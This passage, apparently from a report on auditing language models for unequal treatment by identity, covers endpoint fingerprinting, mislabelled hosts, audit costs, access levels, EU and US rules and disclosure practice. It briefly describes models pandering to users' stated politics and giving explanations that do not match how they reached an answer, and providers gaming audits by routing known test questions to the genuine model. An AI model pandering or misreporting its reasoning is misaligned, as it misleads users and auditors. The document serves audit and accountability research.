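With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method identified the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was 54.5 percent with ten answers and 98.4 percent with all 96. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method can only return models on its list, so it will match an unlisted model to the most similar listed one.

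Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter. Each endpoint was one host's copy of one of 13 open-weight models, and 92 endpoints gave answers that matched the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Another company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The advertised model with reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved |
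| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

The evidence against the Llama endpoint is strong. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three test messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Llama but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

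One mislabelled endpoint can spoil an audit. On the day of Parikh's test, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that didn't specify a host were billed at that endpoint's token counts. An auditor who let OpenRouter choose the host that day could have published findings about Llama in which 40 percent of the replies came from Gemma. Young and Matthews avoided this risk by using one fixed host per model.

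The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on no calls at three, and on 38 percent of calls at one, so an auditor should record the host and the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

Closed models have fewer hosts, but Parikh found signs that some receive hidden text even through an API. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Over 15,680 calls, the extra tokens would add more than 19 million to an input budget of 4.7 million, though most of them qualify for a lower cached price. GPT-5.5 and three other OpenAI models gave the current date, although the bill showed no extra tokens. Parikh sent all these requests through OpenRouter, so he couldn't tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added the information.

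Auditors can also use one-word questions to look for changes over time. When Parikh retested 14 models up to three months later, their most common answers were the same for 89 percent of questions, which suggests they hadn't changed much. But an update could alter a model's advice about pay without changing which poet it names. A provider that knows the one-word questions could also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can check for changes more directly by repeating a fixed sample of the audit's own prompts every day.

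### How to spend less

A pilot can save more than it costs. A pilot that asks 100 questions ten times each takes 1,000 calls and costs about $106 on GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning. If it shows that the noise floor is 5 percent instead of the assumed 10, the main audit needs half as many prompts, which saves $834 in each round. The auditor should use the pilot to estimate noise and token counts, not to select groups that happen to show a gap.

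Short answers save a smaller share of an audit's cost than they used to. Kearney and colleagues restricted replies to "Yes", "No" or a number partly to limit costs. For a model that doesn't reason, cutting replies from 600 tokens to 10 would lower a bill of $414 to $44. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the same cut would lower the bill only from $1,668 to about $1,300.

Sequential testing lets an audit stop early when a gap is large. Five uncorrected checks at the 5 percent level raise the overall risk of a false alarm to about 14 percent. Pocock's method, a standard correction, lowers the p-value threshold at each of the five checks to 0.016. The auditor has to choose the number of checks in advance, and the audit may need up to 23 percent more prompts, or about 2,410 instead of 1,960. But if the true gap is four points, the audit has almost a two-in-three chance of detecting it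 at the first check, after about 480 prompts. A planned sequence would also have made Vohra and Ravikiran's enlarged ranking test more convincing.

The auditor can also save calls by dividing them unequally. If seven groups are each compared with white men, random variation in the replies to the white man's version affects all seven results. Sending that version √7 times as often as each of the others, or about 26 times for every 10, gives the same precision as an equal split with 17 percent fewer calls.

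Some questions are more informative than others, so an auditor can choose a smaller set. Wang and colleagues used a published method to cut six benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. Their website tests would hardly have been possible without this reduction. Parikh found that ten well-chosen questions, asked twice each, identified the model 81 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for ten random ones. But when he repeated the selection on different answers from the same models, only four of the ten questions were selected again. Questions that worked well on last year's models may work less well on new ones, so the auditor should keep some randomly chosen questions for comparison.

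Shared material saves the work of writing and checking prompts. Kearney and colleagues took their conversations from PRISM, and Vohra and Ravikiran took their applicants and names from earlier public releases. But everyone who uses a collection inherits its limits. The applicant collection has only 12 profiles for each field, and making more calls cannot show how a model treats people unlike those 12. Developers may also train their models on public test material.

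Analysing published replies is cheaper still, because it requires no new calls. For example, another researcher could use the raw replies to calculate a noise floor that an earlier audit left out, provided the auditors had sent each prompt more than once.

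## Who can require access, and how should findings be disclosed?

An outsider can spend a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to find out whether a closed model recommends an applicant named Jamal for a flat less often than one named Logan. But only the provider holds the records needed to explain the gap or work out how many real applicants it affects. As of December 2026, regulators in the European Union can demand some of those records, and approved researchers should gain a limited right to data about ChatGPT in January 2027. In the United States, six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but their published commitments concern safety and don't mention unequal treatment.

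### What each level of access would settle

| Access | What an auditor could learn | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the name changes the answer, and by how much | The cause, and how the model handles untested prompts |
| Token probabilities | The same gap from far fewer calls, if the model doesn't reason first | The same |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model infers race from the name and uses it | Where the association came from |
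| Training records and earlier versions | Which stage of training created or reduced the gap | How often users meet it |
| Product logs | How often people make such requests, and what the product adds to them | Most users' race, unless they state it |

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer that knows the tests can correct its answers to them without fixing the cause. Asking the model whether the name affected its answer doesn't help either, because models' explanations often fail to match the process that produced the answer.

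Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of deeper access with a model that may pander to users who state their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples, but one with access to the model's activations can train a simple classifier on them to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues count that as stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two users differently.

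The classifier will rarely fail on an explicit cue such as "I'm conservative", because those words almost certainly leave some trace in the model's activations. The test is better suited to names and dialect. Even then, a successful classifier shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, the auditor has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change.

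*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats queries as the minimum for any audit. It adds that they work on any model, whatever its internal design, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible for identity-linked differences, because auditors can establish that Jamal fares worse only from the model's replies, and they need internal access to find out why.

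An auditor can also use training records to decide what to test. Casper and colleagues note that if a narrow group of people wrote or rated the training examples, the model may have absorbed that group's biases.

Product logs matter because the average difference that users meet depends on what they ask:

$$\bar{D}_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k D_k$$

Here D is the difference on one kind of request, k, and w is that kind's share of all requests. An outsider can measure each D but not the shares. Suppose 2 percent of stories contain a harmful stereotype and 0.05 percent of other replies do. The overall rate is 0.07 percent if stories make up 1 percent of requests, and 0.25 percent if they make up 10 percent.

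### Security, privacy and independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months testing one system. They get API access to several versions, see token probabilities and reasoning text, and can switch safety filters on and off. Being able to switch the filters would help with cases like Google's advice about being alone with an Algerian, where outsiders couldn't tell whether a filter or the model was responsible.

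The second level takes months and adds staff interviews, incident records and samples of training data and logs. Auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. The third level gives auditors access to the weights and continues for years, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the fourth infeasible today.

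Companies object that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements. The company could also give auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests, then run those tests on the real model and data. Auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

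An audit has to protect the auditor's test prompts as well as the company's material, because a company that sees the prompts can train on them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the software group OpenMined that used secure hardware to hide each side's material from the other. So far the trial has covered only small systems that aren't in public use.

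Product logs pose a harder privacy problem. An auditor could write the analysis and have the provider run it on private chats and return only totals, but totals for a small group can still reveal individuals. Comparing racial groups would also require someone to guess users' race, often from names, and those guesses would be least reliable for people whose names don't suggest their group.

Auditors' independence may be the weakest point of current proposals. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees not to depend on the findings, but acknowledge that an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Rules in other industries often treat dependence on one client as a concern once that client provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that share because there are so few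 leading AI companies. At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to fund the audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

The proposal's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as emotional dependence. None of them names unequal treatment, though it could count as unintended behaviour. Brundage and colleagues tested their list against 300 recorded AI incidents and set aside those without very significant harm. A two-point gap in rental approvals might never be recorded as an incident, because no single applicant would know about it.

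### What European law gives outsiders

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible sources. The European Commission can demand the documentation. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through an API or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. Academics and journalists have no such right under the Act. They can only send evidence to the Commission, which decides whether to investigate.

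The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, offers researchers more. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with this classification. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act names non-discrimination among those rights.

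Article 40 of the Act will give researchers two routes to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request internal data to study systemic risks or how well the company reduces them. Article 40(12) requires no vetting and covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), researchers outside the EU can use both routes if they belong to a non-profit institution and study systemic risks to the EU. But companies may screen applicants for public data, so an auditor may need permission from the company under study.

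It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rights will cover. The classification is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission hasn't decided whether it is one. If only search counts, the rules might cover a question about current tenancy law but not a request for salary advice that the model answers from its training.

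Public data will probably be of little use for identity audits, since nearly all conversations are private. The vetted route is more promising because a researcher could request, for example, refusal rates on similar questions in German and Turkish. But the right covers data, so it may not require OpenAI to run a new experiment, such as replaying chats under other names. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) identifies two further obstacles: nobody is sure what counts as a systemic risk, and researchers often don't know what data a company holds.

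Experience with social media suggests that a legal right to access data can still yield poor data. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded everything that two test accounts saw on TikTok and Meta's platforms during two election periods. They then looked up the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces and concluded that the interfaces are inadequate for meaningful independent audits. Two accounts can't represent all users, but the method would work well for chatbots. An auditor could save the replies that test accounts receive and check whether the data OpenAI supplies match them.

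Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews divert readers from news sites. A researcher could try the same route to find out how often these summaries warned users about particular nationalities.

### Hiring rules in the United States

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the callback rates of 6.45 and 9.65 percent would give a ratio of 0.67.

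A regulator needs both the impact ratio and a counterfactual audit because they measure different things. When calculated on real applicants, the impact ratio compares people whose qualifications may differ. A tool that ignores names can therefore have a low ratio, and a tool that penalises Black-sounding names can have a ratio of 1 if the Black applicants are better qualified.

The city's rule places the duty on employers and gives outside researchers no access to the tool. If the tool runs on a closed model, the rule does not require the model's developer to help. The published ratio also covers a past period, and the employer's software may have switched to a newer model since then.

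Some states have added duties for employers. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers and applicants about its use. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. A rejected applicant who sues may be able to obtain such records through the court, but an academic auditor generally can't.

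### The auditors promised by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House has since published. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

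None of these commitments mentions discrimination or bias, so the auditors will examine unequal treatment only if a company's contract or standards include it. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, but her question is fair when each company hires its own auditor.

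Adding an identity test to an audit would cost little. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. For $300,000, auditors could run the eight-identity audit described earlier about 180 times on GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning. They could also see filters and unreleased versions that outsiders can't.

### Protection for researchers who test without permission

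Outsiders still conduct most identity audits without an invitation from the company. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who planned to use false profiles to test job websites for discrimination asked a US court whether they risked prosecution. The court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the federal computer fraud law. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

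*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also agree not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers or an appeals process would distinguish research from abuse. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. In October 2024, however, US copyright authorities declined to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

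The proposal had still largely not been put into practice in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended similar protections to lawmakers and developers. Their version would protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions, but only if they follow accepted practice and don't misuse sensitive information. They point out that companies can publish testing permissions and a promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation.

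For identity audits, such a promise should explicitly allow invented users. Testing memory requires pairs of accounts with false histories, and testing crisis advice requires messages that look like real distress. A promise written mainly for security researchers may cover neither. The promise should also leave the decision to publish with the researcher, since a company that could veto publication would control which biases the public hears about.

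### Reporting a flaw

Software companies have long had procedures for people who report security holes. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed extending these procedures to other flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standardised reports, companies would accept reports on a broad range of problems, and a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. The centre would help when several companies' models share a bias, or when developers have built products on a faulty model and might not otherwise hear of the problem.

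One working attack is enough to prove a security hole, but a report of unequal treatment needs more evidence because a single insulting reply to a user named Jamal could be chance. The report should include the matched prompts, the number of times each was repeated, and the noise floor (how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same), so that the company can reproduce the rate of such replies.

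Auditors also have less reason to delay publication than security researchers, who wait because attackers could exploit the holes they find. Publishing a gap in salary advice doesn't help attackers, and every week of delay leaves more users with worse advice. Giving the company a few weeks' notice is still useful, because it may spot a factual error or preserve a model it was about to retire. The auditor should set the publication date when giving notice, and shorten the wait if the problem could seriously harm people, as when a model fails to give some users a crisis line.

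The auditor should notify the company only after collecting all the replies, including repeat runs, because the company could otherwise change the model during collection. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting companies correct errors and respond to draft findings, and recording their responses so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

Publishing the prompts lets others check the work. An auditor can withhold a random subset, as a provider might, to test later whether a model has learned the published prompts. The auditor can also post a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, which would let others detect any later change to it.

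The company could read the hidden prompts, since the auditor has already sent them to its servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without consent. They also suggest including distinctive "canary" text that would later show whether a model had trained on it. If the company hasn't made that commitment, the auditor should write new prompts for each round.

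### What an audit report should state

The entries in the right-hand column describe an invented audit of a model that screens rental applicants.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact name requested and the name returned, and whether the provider can redirect it | Undated name, which the provider can redirect |
| Dates | First and last call, and any change detected between them | 2 to 6 November, daily check prompts stable |
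| Access path | API or website, host, account type, system prompt, reasoning and sampling settings | Provider's own API, landlord's system prompt, default reasoning |
| Cues | Every name or phrase, where it appeared, and how often the model recognised the group | 20 names per group in the application, race recognised for 60% |
| Noise floor | How often identical prompts got different answers | 10% of pairs |
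| Smallest detectable effect | The difference the audit had an 80% chance of finding | 2 percentage points, from 1,960 pairs |
| Refusals | The rate for each group, and how the analysis treats them | Jamal 3.1%, Logan 2.9%, reported as a separate outcome |
| Results, including null ones | Every planned comparison with its interval, and the equivalence margin | −0.5 points (90% interval −1.7 to 0.7), within the 2-point margin |
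| Funding | Money, free credits and ties to any provider, and who could veto publication | University grant, no credits, no veto |

Of these items, null results are the easiest to leave out. If 20 teams each test a cue that has no effect, and only the one with a chance finding publishes, readers will see a bias that doesn't exist. A company that funds several audits and releases only the reassuring ones creates the opposite error. Auditors can guard against both by publicly registering their comparisons before they first query the model, so anyone can notice when a result is missing.
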